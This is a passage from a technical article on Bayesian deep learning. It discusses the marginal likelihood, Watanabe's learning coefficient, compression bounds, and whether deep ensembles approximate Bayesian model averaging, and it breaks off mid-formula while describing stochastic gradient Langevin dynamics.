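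Tuning the prior on the training data breaks the third assumption. In the extreme case, a prior concentrated on one function that memorises the training set gives P(D) = 1, however badly that function predicts on new inputs. Lotfi and colleagues produced a milder case by using a small neural network as the mean function of a Gaussian process and tuning that network to maximise the marginal likelihood. The resulting model fitted its 50 training points but made wrong and very confident predictions beyond them. Choosing among k models fixed in advance is much safer, since it adds only ln k to the numerator, or about 14 for a million models. Tuning a continuous setting searches infinitely many models, so this correction gives no guarantee.

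Valle Pérez and colleagues computed the bound for networks trained on 10,000 images, with each dataset's ten classes merged into two groups of five.

| Dataset | Convolutional network: test error | Bound | Fully connected network: test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

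The bounds put the three datasets in the right order of difficulty and rose with the true error as label corruption increased. Bounds that depend only on the capacity of the network could do neither. However, the bounds are loose. For the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the bound was worse than the 50% that a uniform prior gives, so the estimated marginal likelihood was lower than the probability of producing the training labels by coin tosses. The trained network still classified 66% of the test images correctly. Under these assumptions, a high marginal likelihood guarantees a low error, but the error can also be low when the marginal likelihood is low.

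### Early predictions count as much as late ones

Lotfi and colleagues explain why the two can come apart. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the training data under the prior, whereas generalisation depends on how well the posterior predicts further data. The chain rule of probability shows the difference:

ln P(D) = ln p(D₁) + ln p(D₂|D₁) + ... + ln p(Dₙ|D₁,...,Dₙ₋₁).

Each term in the log marginal likelihood scores the prediction of one example from those before it. The last terms resemble a test of the trained model, but the first terms count equally and score predictions made from almost no data. Cross-validation holds back some of the training examples, fits the model to the rest and scores its predictions for those held back. In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, Fong and Holmes (2020) prove that the log marginal likelihood amounts to cross-validation averaged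 over every choice and number of held-back examples, including the case where all are held back and the model has nothing to learn from.

A simple estimation problem shows how much the early terms can matter. Suppose 100 observations come from a normal distribution with variance one and an unknown mean that is close to zero. One model gives the mean a normal prior with standard deviation 10, and the other uses a standard deviation of 1,000. The first observation has about 100 times lower density under the wider prior. After it, both posteriors for the mean are centred almost exactly on the observed value, with variances of 0.990 and 0.999999. The two models' later predictions are practically identical, but the marginal likelihood of the first model is still about 100 times higher.

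The marginal likelihood can also favour a worse predictor. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies. They compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only the lowest three, using a standard normal prior for every coefficient. The nine-frequency model fitted the true function much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model, which favours the smaller model by a factor of about 65 billion. On average, the nine-frequency model made better predictions once it had seen about 50 points, but its poor earlier predictions kept its marginal likelihood lower until there were nearly 300.

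The prior caused the problem, because high frequencies had small coefficients in the true function. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the nine-frequency model a prior whose variance shrank with frequency, its marginal likelihood matched the small model's and its predictions stayed as good as before. They accept that a good prior makes the problem less severe, but point out that people usually compare models because they do not know which prior is good.

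Early mistakes can reverse a close comparison between models without undermining an explanation of why networks do far better than chance. In the wave example, the gap of 24.9 between the two models is large for 100 points, but adding it to the earlier calculation with 10,000 examples would raise the error bound only from 9.6% to 9.9%. However, learning to recognise images takes thousands of examples, so early predictions make up a large share of the total there. This may be one reason why the bound for the convolutional network on MNIST is six times its test error.

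### Dropping the early terms

As a remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the first terms of the sum. They update the prior on the first part of the training data and score only the predictions for the rest. When they used 85 of the 100 points for updating, this score strongly favoured the nine-frequency model.

They then compared 25 convolutional and residual networks of different widths and depths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When every weight had a prior variance of 0.01, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. At variances of 10 and 1,000 the correlation became negative, although the prior variance hardly affected accuracy. The conditional score correlated positively with accuracy at both small and large variances. The ordinary marginal likelihood again correlated positively with accuracy when they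 tuned a separate prior variance for each layer. When they tuned a single variance for the whole network, the correlation stayed negative among the plain convolutional networks.

This is weaker evidence against the marginal likelihood than it appears, because nobody can compute the marginal likelihood exactly for such networks. The experiment used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with one bell curve around the trained weights. This approximation misses every other region that fits the data, and it heavily penalises networks with many weights. Lotfi and colleagues answer that the wave example and their Gaussian process experiments needed no approximation and showed the same kind of failure.

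The conditional score's success is also less surprising given how they computed it. They trained each network on 80% of the training data, used 5% to adjust the width of the approximate posterior, and scored the average prediction of 20 posterior samples on the remaining 15%. This is close to an ordinary validation test, and they report that the validation loss of the averaged model predicted test accuracy about equally well. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the prior, because it shows only that performance on one held-out set predicts performance on another.

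The conditional score stands out more when it is used to tune many settings at once. In deep kernel learning, a neural network transforms the inputs of a Gaussian process, and the usual method adjusts all the network's weights to maximise the marginal likelihood. Maximising the conditional marginal likelihood instead gave better predictions when data were scarce, but the advantage disappeared as the training set grew.

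Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, objects that the conditional score has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since it still averages over part of the learning curve. The model that can come closest to the truth may learn slowly because its prior conflicts with the data. On a simple binary task of this kind, the conditional score could also prefer the model that generalised worse. Kirsch adds that the scores agree once there is enough data, but that a large dataset can still count as "low" data.

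### Counting weights that the data do not determine

Statisticians often approximate the marginal likelihood with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). With n examples, the data usually determine a weight to within about 1/√n, so each weight contributes an Occam factor of roughly 1/√n. For k weights, this gives

ln P(D) ≈ ln p(D|ŵ) − (k/2) ln n.

For the small Inception network in the random-label experiment, k is about 1.65 million and n is 50,000, so the penalty is 8.9 million. Guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives the training labels a log probability of −115,000. According to BIC, the network is therefore a far worse model of CIFAR-10 than guessing.

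BIC fails here because the data do not determine most of the weights. In singular models, including neural networks, the weight settings that give the best function form curves or surfaces instead of isolated points. *A Parsimonious Tour* (2019), a review of Bayesian model comparison, lists singular models as one of three especially challenging families. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe derived the correct penalty for them, which to leading order is λ ln n, where λ is called the learning coefficient. Apart from logarithmic factors, the prior probability of weights whose expected loss is within a small amount t of the minimum shrinks as t^λ, so a larger λ means that good weights become rare more quickly as t decreases. In an ordinary model λ = k/2, but in a singular model it can be far smaller.

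The product model f(x) = w₁w₂x shows the difference when the true slope is zero. With n observations, the data cannot distinguish a slope within about 1/√n of zero from zero itself. The table gives the prior probability that the slope falls in this range under standard normal priors. For comparison, it includes a line with one weight, f(x) = bx, and a line with a separate intercept and slope, both of which must be within 1/√n of zero.

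| Number of observations | One weight | Product of two weights | Separate intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0% | 21.8% | 0.63% |
| 10,000 | 0.80% | 3.6% | 0.0064% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.080% | 0.51% | 0.000064% |
| λ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

From the first row to the third, n grows by a factor of 10,000. The probability falls by a factor of 100 for the single weight and 10,000 for the separate intercept and slope. It falls by a factor of only 43 for the product, which also has two weights. The slope is zero wherever w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0, so only one weight has to be small. This gives λ = 1/2, where BIC would use 1. The fall is slightly slower than for the single weight because Watanabe's formula also has a smaller term in ln ln n. For a product of ten weights, λ is still 1/2, while BIC would use 5.

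The learning coefficient also describes later predictions. By the chain rule, the expected excess loss on the next example is the increase in λ ln n, which is about λ/n. The width of the prior usually changes only a constant independent of n. In the example of the unknown mean, both priors have λ = 1/2, and the factor of 100 between them is part of that constant. Two models can therefore have different marginal likelihoods but predict later examples equally well. This suggests that λ is a better guide to generalisation than P(D) when there are enough data.

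Watanabe's formula holds in the limit where n grows while the model stays fixed, and networks with more weights than examples are far from that limit. If the formula did apply to the small Inception network, the network could beat guessing only if λ were below about 10,600, less than 1% of the number of weights. The theory shows how λ can be that small, but it does not establish that it is for this network.

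### Flatness or the probability of the function

The Occam factor also gives a reason to expect flat solutions to generalise, because the posterior is wide where the loss barely changes around the trained weights. Flatness is much easier to measure than P(D), but rescaling the weights can change it without changing the function. In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) compared flatness with P(f), the prior probability of the function a network had learned. P(f) does not depend on the scale of the trained weights.

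They used two binary classification tasks: MNIST digits from 0 to 4 against the rest, with 500 training images, and cars against cats from CIFAR-10, with 5,000. To obtain networks that all fitted the training data but generalised differently, they added wrongly labelled images to the training set, up to the number of correctly labelled ones. They measured sharpness, the opposite of flatness, by how much the loss could rise within a small box around the trained weights. They estimated P(f) as the probability of a network's labels for all the training and test images under the matching Gaussian process.

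With plain SGD, test accuracy correlated closely with log P(f) but only loosely with flatness. When the fully connected networks were trained with Adam, or with Entropy-SGD, an optimiser that seeks flat regions, the correlation between flatness and accuracy broke down, while the correlation with log P(f) stayed almost the same. Adam weakened the correlation between flatness and accuracy less in ResNet-50, a much larger convolutional network.

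Zhang, Reid and colleagues also followed one network during training. It fitted all its training data after 140 passes. Over the next several hundred passes, the sharpness kept falling although the function and its P(f) did not change. When they rescaled the weights, the sharpness jumped while P(f) stayed the same, and further training soon brought the sharpness back down. Flatness therefore depends partly on the length and method of training, so it is at best an indirect measure of what the network has learned.

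The comparison gives less support to P(f) as a practical predictor. Estimating P(f) requires the network's predictions for the test images, though not their correct labels. The experiment also varied generalisation in only one way, by forcing networks to memorise wrong labels. Memorising makes a function more irregular, and a prior that favours simple functions gives irregular ones low probability. The result supports the link between simplicity and generalisation but does not show that P(f) can rank networks trained normally on clean data. Zhang, Reid and colleagues say that the close correlation still lacks a proper theoretical explanation.

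### Bounds from compression

Both P(D) and P(f) are hard to compute for a large network. Compression bounds avoid the difficulty by using a different prior. They start from a version of the single-function bound that allows training errors. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √{[ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n},

where h is the trained network. Wilson emphasises that P(h) can be any prior fixed in advance, even one that played no part in training. A poor choice makes the bound loose but not false.

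The usual prior gives h a probability of about 2^(−K), where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of h given the architecture. K is at most the size of any compressed file that stores the network. To calculate a bound, one trains the network by any method, measures its training error, compresses the network and puts the file size into the formula.

The network must compress extremely well for this to work. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a file of 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, adds 24 percentage points to the training error. Storing the small Inception's weights at 32 bits each takes about 53 million bits, so the formula gives a useless bound of more than 1,900%. To shrink the file, researchers restrict how the network is trained, remove weights and round the rest. Wilson reports that one bound obtained this way guarantees, with at least 95% probability, a test error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10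 for a network with millions of weights.

Researchers have also obtained informative bounds for language models, some with billions of weights. These bounds require extra theory because successive words in a text are not independent and the loss on a single word has no upper limit. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues wrote that adding weights usually improves generalisation but loosens PAC-Bayes bounds. Wilson, one of those colleagues, reports that more recent bounds are tighter for larger models because these can be compressed into smaller files after training. According to Wilson, recent bounds also describe the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a language model's loss to its size and the amount of training text.

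These results are central to Wilson's reply to the random-label experiment. Zhang and colleagues, who ran that experiment, had proposed that any explanation of generalisation must distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones. Bounds based on compression or on the marginal likelihood pass this test, while measures of capacity fail it. As with P(D), however, part of this success is automatic, because no method can compress random labels.

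A compression bound can certify that a particular trained network will generalise, but it does not explain why training produced a compressible network, which matters for the Bayesian explanation. The analyst chooses the short-description prior, which need not resemble the network's own P(f). Lotfi and colleagues note that the techniques that tighten the bounds, such as removing and rounding weights, often make the network predict worse. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound that tests the Bayesian explanation more directly, because it relies on an estimate of the network's own prior, but this bound is looser and depends on how closely SGD follows the posterior.

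## Why average over many networks instead of choosing one?

The argument for averaging comes from probability theory and concerns the best prediction to make while several hypotheses remain possible. It does not depend on why a single trained network generalises.

Suppose the prior and the likelihood state what a person really believes. Once the person has seen the data D, the Bayesian average p(y|x,D) is their probability for each label y of a new input x. If they announce some other prediction q, their log loss will be −ln q(y), where y is the label that turns out to be correct. By their own beliefs, the expected loss is

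−Σ p(y|x,D) ln q(y) = H + KL.

H is the entropy of p(y|x,D), which does not depend on q. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p(y|x,D). It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the average, p(y|x,D), has the lowest expected loss.

For example, suppose one hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.4 and gives class A a probability of 0.9. Three others each have a posterior probability of 0.2 and give class A a probability of 0.1. The posterior-weighted average probability of A is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. The losses below are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

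| Prediction | Probability of A | Loss if A | Loss if B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable hypothesis | 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.38 |
| Any one of the others | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 | 1.03 |
| Bayesian average | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The most probable hypothesis has twice the expected loss of the average, and it predicts the less likely class with 90% confidence. Wilson and Izmailov attribute the well-known overconfidence of ordinary networks to relying on a single hypothesis in this way, which ignores every other explanation of the data. But the argument for averaging gives no guarantee if the prior is not what the person believes, or if the model is misspecified, so that none of its hypotheses is true.

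### What the data leave open

If all four hypotheses had given A a probability of 0.9, the average would also be 0.9 and averaging would make no difference. Averaging helps when hypotheses that the data have not ruled out disagree. Wilson and Izmailov expect it to help most in neural networks, where the data are consistent with a great many different functions. They cite experiments in which paths of low loss connect separately trained networks. The networks along such a path all perform well but make different predictions on new inputs.

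A region of weight space contributes to the average according to its posterior mass, which is its density multiplied by its volume. Suppose a narrow region has 1,000 times the density of a broad one, and the broad one is twice as wide in every direction. With a single weight, the narrow region has 500 times the mass. With 100 weights, the broad region has 2^100, or about 10^30, times the volume, and so about 10^27 times the mass. A search for the MAP estimate would end in the narrow region, which contributes almost nothing to the average. Wilson and Izmailov believe that functions that generalise well occupy the broad regions, which is the volume hypothesis again. The evidence for it from guess and check is mixed.

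Nobody can evaluate every weight setting, so in practice one has to choose a few networks to average. In the example above, two networks that both compute the most probable function still predict 0.9, with an expected loss of 1.38. One network from each side, counted equally, gives 0.5 and an expected loss of 0.69, almost as good as the exact average. Near-identical functions matter in the exact average because together they determine how much weight their function gets, but a second copy adds nothing to an estimate made from a few networks. Wilson and Izmailov conclude that a good approximation needs functional diversity, meaning networks that fit the data and predict differently, more than it needs faithful samples from the posterior.

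### Deep ensembles

Deep ensembles are the simplest way to get such networks. An engineer trains several copies of one architecture on the whole training set, each from different random weights and with the examples in a different order, and averages their predicted probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), they found that five networks did significantly better than one and that using more than ten improved results little further. The compute needed to train and run an ensemble, and the storage it takes up, grow in proportion to its size.

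Wilson and Izmailov argue that deep ensembles, which many researchers describe as a non-Bayesian rival to Bayesian methods, approximate the Bayesian average better than many methods that are called Bayesian. An ensemble replaces the posterior with several spikes, usually in different basins (regions from which training leads to the same solution), whereas ordinary training uses only one. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) derives the ensemble's formulas by assuming that the posterior is an equal mixture of spikes at local MAP estimates.

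Wilson and Izmailov tested the claim on a regression problem with 120 data points, using a network small enough to compute a near-exact average. They did this with 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that draws from the true posterior if run long enough. They compared the result with an ensemble of 50 networks and with variational inference, which approximates the posterior by the closest match in a convenient family of distributions, here Gaussians that treat each weight as independent. The ensemble came closer to the near-exact average as they added networks. Drawing more samples from the variational approximation hardly helped, because they all came from one basin. The approximation also greatly underestimated the uncertainty in the gaps between data points.

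One objection is that an ensemble has no posterior weights. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives formulas for an ensemble's mean and variance with equal weights and with each member weighted by its probability, and the results can differ widely. If the two sides in the earlier example had posterior weights of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.4 and 0.6, an equal mixture of two networks would have an expected loss of 0.69, against 0.34 for the exact average, and choosing the most probable hypothesis would be almost perfect.

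Another objection is that adding members does not, in general, bring the ensemble to the posterior. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, derive both ensembles and variational inference from one problem, which is to find the distribution Q over weights that minimises

(average loss under Q) + λ KL(Q‖p),

where p is the prior over weights. If the loss is −ln p(D|w) and λ = 1, the solution is the exact posterior. Variational inference looks for the best Q within a restricted family. Deep ensembles correspond to λ = 0, where nothing keeps Q close to the prior and each member simply moves downhill from its starting point. Wild and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, the chance that a member ends in a particular minimum equals the probability of starting somewhere that leads there. They conclude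 that the method is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

The theorem does not show how far this distribution is from the posterior. If SGD finds each function with roughly its posterior probability, as Mingard and colleagues argue, ensemble members are approximate draws from the posterior. Their predictions should then be weighted equally, because more probable functions already appear more often in the ensemble. But when Mingard and colleagues trained networks on partly random labels, the distribution of functions SGD found diverged from the posterior, so whether an ensemble approximates the Bayesian average depends partly on the task.

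In small ensembles, aiming for the solution for λ above zero may make little difference. Wild and colleagues compared plain ensembles with two versions designed to reach that solution. One added random noise to the training steps, and the other added both noise and a force that pushes members apart. Over eight regression datasets, the plain version had the best log loss on three, the noisy version on three and the repelling version on two. They explain this with a toy loss that has 2,000 minima. In an ensemble of 20 members, 16 were alone in their basins, and neither noise nor repulsion moved them out.

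Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, offer a different defence. They choose the prior from the data, by maximising the marginal likelihood over all possible priors. The priors that achieve the maximum put all their probability on weights that maximise the likelihood. These weights all have the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble of networks with such weights is therefore an exact Bayesian average under one of these priors.

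This result is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer an average. A single network that fits the training data as well as possible meets the same condition, however badly it predicts new data, as is the case with any prior tuned freely on the training data. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues concede that such priors could be called too strong because they "trivialize Bayesian inference".

### Averaging hypotheses or combining them

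Bayesian model averaging, even when computed exactly, assumes that a single hypothesis generated all the data. It spreads weight over several hypotheses only because there is not yet enough data to identify that one. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls this "soft model selection". The average is therefore not designed to find the best combination of imperfect models.

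In Minka's example, a point belongs to the class if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles. Each hypothesis is that one particular circle marks the class. An equal vote of the three is always right. The Bayesian average starts near that vote, but one circle fits slightly better than the others, so its weight grows towards 1 and accuracy falls as data accumulate. The same happens with two hypotheses whose error rates are 20% and 19.99%. The remedy is to treat each weighted combination of circles as a hypothesis and average over those, because that average converges to the equal vote.

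Wilson accepts the distinction and counts deep ensembles as averaging. Every member has the same architecture, so as the data narrow the posterior to one function, all the members should converge on it. Wilson thinks this convergence is often desirable because a large network can represent so many functions.

Recent measurements at practical scales show little sign that disagreement between networks shrinks as training data grows. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models that differed only in their random seeds. They measured disagreement by the spread, which is how far the ensemble's loss falls below the average loss of its members. After an early phase, more training data changed the spread little. The members may therefore be making different errors that cancel, which would make the ensemble closer to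 a combination of models than Wilson's account suggests.

### MultiSWAG and double descent

A deep ensemble uses one point from each basin, whereas Wilson and Izmailov's MultiSWAG also averages within basins. It builds on SWAG, which records the weights that SGD passes through late in training and fits a Gaussian to them. MultiSWAG does this for several independently trained networks, draws 20 weight settings from each Gaussian and averages all the predictions. Training takes as long as for a deep ensemble of the same number of networks, but each prediction takes 20 times as much computation. A variant called MultiSWA needs less computation because it uses only the centre of each Gaussian.

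They compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 images damaged in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. MultiSWAG generally had the lowest log loss, and its advantage was greatest on badly damaged images or when there were few independent networks. With ten networks, it was also better calibrated on the more severe damage. MultiSWA usually beat deep ensembles too, although it averages no more networks than they do. Part of the improvement therefore came from better members, since this kind of training seeks out flat regions, and only part from averaging within basins. (Damaged images are a case of covariate shift, a change in the inputs between training and use, under which more exact Bayesian averages can do surprisingly badly.)

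Wilson and Izmailov also studied double descent, a common pattern in which test error falls, then rises, then falls again as a network grows. If the prior over functions is sensible and the averaging is thorough, extra flexibility should not increase test error, so the rise should disappear. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, at many widths on CIFAR-100, with the original labels and with 10% or 20% of them randomly reshuffled.

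| Method | Networks averaged | Double descent |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1 | present, and pronounced with reshuffled labels |
| SWAG | 20 from one basin | weaker, but still clear with 20% reshuffled |
| MultiSWAG | 100 from five runs, or 200 from ten runs with 20% reshuffled | absent |

When Wilson and Izmailov reshuffled 20% of the labels, the error fell steadily as they added independent runs to the average, and the double descent bump flattened. This matches the prediction but could have other explanations, since averaging cancels random differences between training runs whether or not the runs sample a posterior. Wilson and Izmailov also note that carefully tuned weight decay can reduce double descent in a single network.

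### Would one larger network do as well?

The computation used to train five networks could instead train one that is five times larger. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network can bring the same benefits as an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, four ResNet-18 networks and one wider network had nearly identical Brier scores (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), and both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. Ensembles were not unusually robust either, since their performance on ordinary images predicted their performance on images from a shifted distribution in the same way as for single networks.

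*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) analyses regression models with random hidden units, in which only the output layer learns. It proves that if each member has more weights than it needs to fit the data, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The predictions match exactly when there is no penalty on the weights. The proof covers only models with fixed features, so it may not carry over to networks that learn their own.

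Other experiments favoured ensembles. In *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (2020), Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues found that ensembles were more accurate than single large models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet while using less computation, and that the margin widened as the models grew. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) reports that splitting a wide network into several thinner ones helps once the memory budget is large enough. *On the Effectiveness of Neural Ensembles for Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2021) reports that ensembles of shallow ResNet and VGG networks beat deeper single networks by about 3 to 15 percentage points, and that ensembles generally beat wider single networks by about 1 to 5.

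Work on language models now suggests that the disagreement is mainly due to the amount of data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixed the training text at 200 million tokens (pieces of words) and estimated the loss that single networks and ensembles would approach with unlimited compute. For ever larger single networks with well-tuned weight decay, the limit was 3.43 nats per token. For ensembles of ever more networks, each with 300 million weights, it was 3.34, or 3.27 after retuning for large ensembles. An ensemble of just three such networks already had a lower loss than the limit for single networks.

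They then trained one network of 300 million weights to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and also beat 3.43. A single small network can therefore represent most of what the ensemble learned, but ordinary training does not find that solution. This result limits how much of the gain can come from combinations that no single member could express. Minka's analysis would attribute the gain to those combinations.

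In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), Baron, Berman and colleagues, including Wilson, worked out when ensembling is the best use of a limited compute budget. By their rule, training a second network becomes worthwhile once compute exceeds about 14,000 × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of distinct tokens. For 100 million tokens, the threshold is about 2 × 10^19 operations, some 7,000 times the roughly 3 × 10^15 used by the usual recipe of 20 tokens per weight and one pass through the data. Adding networks helps at that point because larger networks overfit repeated data sooner, while averaging over more networks usually reduces overfitting. At 10^20 operations, their full recipe reached a loss below 3.20, compared with 3.35 at best for an earlier recipe, although part of the improvement came from better tuning of the learning rate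 and weight decay.

When data are less scarce, a single larger network usually still does better than an ensemble. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared pairs and triples of language models with single models of the same total size or training compute, and most of the ensembles had a higher loss. The gap narrowed with scale. In one family of models, their fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the gain from ensembling by about 31% and the remaining avoidable loss by about 42%. If both trends continue, ensembles will eventually have a lower loss than comparable single networks, but the 42% figure depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is.

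They also point out that if no network of a given size can represent the truth, every member of the ensemble makes the same error, so the error doesn't show up as disagreement. Members that share part of their training also disagree less than independently trained ones. Two models that branch from a common one halfway through training have about 63% less spread than independent runs, which supports Wilson and Izmailov's emphasis on separate basins.

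### Is the default prior anyone's belief?

The argument from expected loss requires a prior that represents real beliefs, and the usual Gaussian prior over weights may not. Wilson replies that a vague prior over weights often does describe people's beliefs, since they rarely prefer one setting of the weights to another. Wilson adds that training a single network also rests on questionable assumptions, including that a finite dataset is enough to determine the right weights.

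That reply defends the prior over weights better than the prior over functions. With a prior variance of 10 on every weight, a convolutional network drawn at random from the prior assigns most CIFAR-10 images to one class, which nobody expects a sensible classifier to do. Wilson and Izmailov argue that the scale of the prior is badly chosen and that a little data corrects the problem, and they suggest setting the scale by cross-validation. This may well improve predictions, but a prior chosen for its performance no longer expresses beliefs held before seeing the data.

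The language-model results show the same tension. Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay for their largest networks was over 30 times the standard value, and that the best value is lower for each member of a large ensemble than for a single network. Weight decay corresponds at least roughly to a prior over weights, but a prior should not depend on how many networks someone plans to train. The expected-loss argument therefore shows what an ideal reasoner with known beliefs should do, but experiments have to test whether averaging helps actual networks.

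### Are the gains evidence for Bayes?

Some of the gain from averaging is guaranteed for any set of predictors. If q is the probability a network gives the correct label, its loss is −ln q. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the members' average loss. For example, if two networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average loss is 1.20, while their averaged prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Abe and colleagues point out that for the Brier score the gain equals the variance of the members' predictions. Neither result depends on a prior, a posterior or Bayes' rule, so an ensemble having a lower loss than its members' average is not evidence for the Bayesian explanation.

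Some of the most successful ensembles do not use the Bayesian formula. Kim and colleagues average the networks' log probabilities and rescale the result, whereas the Bayesian formula averages the probabilities themselves. If two networks assign a label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.4, Bayesian averaging with equal weights gives 0.70 and their method gives 0.89. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found similar trends with both methods.

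Wilson and Izmailov think it is unproductive to debate whether a method is "really" Bayesian, because a method can draw on Bayesian ideas without following them in every respect. That is reasonable advice for someone designing a predictor. But the prescriptive claim is that the weights in the average should be posterior probabilities, and comparing an ensemble with a single network does not test this. A direct test would compare equally weighted ensembles with averages that follow the true posterior more closely, such as those from long runs of HMC.

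## How hard is the average to compute in a large network?

Comparing an ensemble with the true Bayesian average requires computing that average for a realistic network. The average is an integral over all the weights, and for neural networks it has no closed form. A grid of weight values would also be too large to sum over. With ten million weights and only two values for each, it would have 2^10,000,000 points, a number with about three million digits. The practical alternative is to draw weight settings from the posterior and average their predictions.

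The average is hard to compute in a large network because it is hard to draw from the posterior at all. The number of draws needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of weights. If S draws are independent, the standard error of an averaged probability is at most 0.5/√S, which is 0.16 for ten draws and 0.05 for a hundred.

### Where the probability lies

In many dimensions, nearly all the probability lies far from the point of highest density. For a draw from a standard normal distribution in 10^7 dimensions, the squared length is a sum of 10^7 terms with mean 1, so the length is about √10^7, or 3,162. The random variation in these terms mostly cancels, so more than 99.99% of draws have a length within 3 of that value. The density at the centre is about e^5,000,000 times the density at a typical draw, but the region around the centre has so little volume that draws almost never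 land there.

The mean of a few draws is also far from the centre. With ten draws, each coordinate of the mean has a variance of 1/10, so its length is about √(10^7/10) = 1,000. This also puts it far from the thin shell that contains the draws. Getting within 10 of the centre would take 100,000 draws. The Bayesian average avoids this problem because it averages predictions, not weights.

A real posterior resembles a standard normal in most directions, because the data barely constrain most combinations of weights. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) found in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that most weights in their networks had nearly the same standard deviation under the posterior as under the prior. A MAP estimate is therefore not a typical draw from the posterior. For this reason, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) start their sampler at trained networks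 in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* but run it for tens of thousands of steps before keeping any draws.

### Repeated functions and separate modes

The posterior also contains many copies of every function. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. The units in a single layer of 50 can be ordered in 50!, or about 3 × 10^64, ways. The output also stays the same if one flips the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit, or multiplies a ReLU unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number.

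These copies do not affect the exact average, and a sampler that visits only one copy of each function can still estimate it correctly. However, they make summaries of the weights misleading. In the model f(x) = w₁w₂x, the settings (w₁, w₂) and (−w₁, −w₂) give the same slope and have the same prior density. The posterior mean of both weights is therefore zero, and a network with those mean weights outputs zero whatever slope the data support.

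Modes that compute different functions are a more serious obstacle, since a method that misses them gets the average wrong. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), the posterior has long flat directions in which the weights change but the density often does not, so the usual picture of these modes as isolated bell curves is inaccurate. The paper argues that researchers should learn to sample one region of the posterior properly before trying to cover all of it.

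### Four families of approximation

The Laplace approximation, a single Gaussian around the MAP estimate, misses every other mode. Its width in each direction is set by the curvature of the log posterior at the peak, so it also replaces a curved set of well-fitting settings with a straight one. Suppose a large amount of data shows that the slope of w₁w₂x is 1. The settings that fit then lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and with standard normal priors the MAP estimate is close to (1, 1). The usual version of the approximation has a standard deviation of 1 along the tangent to the curve there. Moving one standard deviation along the tangent gives (1.71, 0.29), where w₁w₂ is 0.5, a slope the data rule out. Practitioners often avoid this error by also linearising the network when they make predictions.

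The full covariance matrix for ten million weights has 10^14 entries, so in large networks people keep only its diagonal or small blocks.

Mean-field variational inference, which looks for the closest match to the posterior among independent Gaussians, needs only a mean and a width for each weight and adjusts them by gradient descent. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks on Embedded and Analog Computing Platforms* (2025) reports that on small networks it took about a hundredth of the operations of a standard sampler. However, it ignores correlations. If two weights have a posterior correlation of 0.99, the best independent Gaussians are seven times too narrow. The measure of closeness heavily penalises probability placed where the posterior has little, so the approximation usually settles on one mode and ignores the rest. (In very wide networks, it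 can even fall back to the prior.)

Stochastic-gradient sampling modifies SGD so that it keeps moving instead of settling. In its simplest form, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), each step is

w ← w + (ε/2) g + √ε z,

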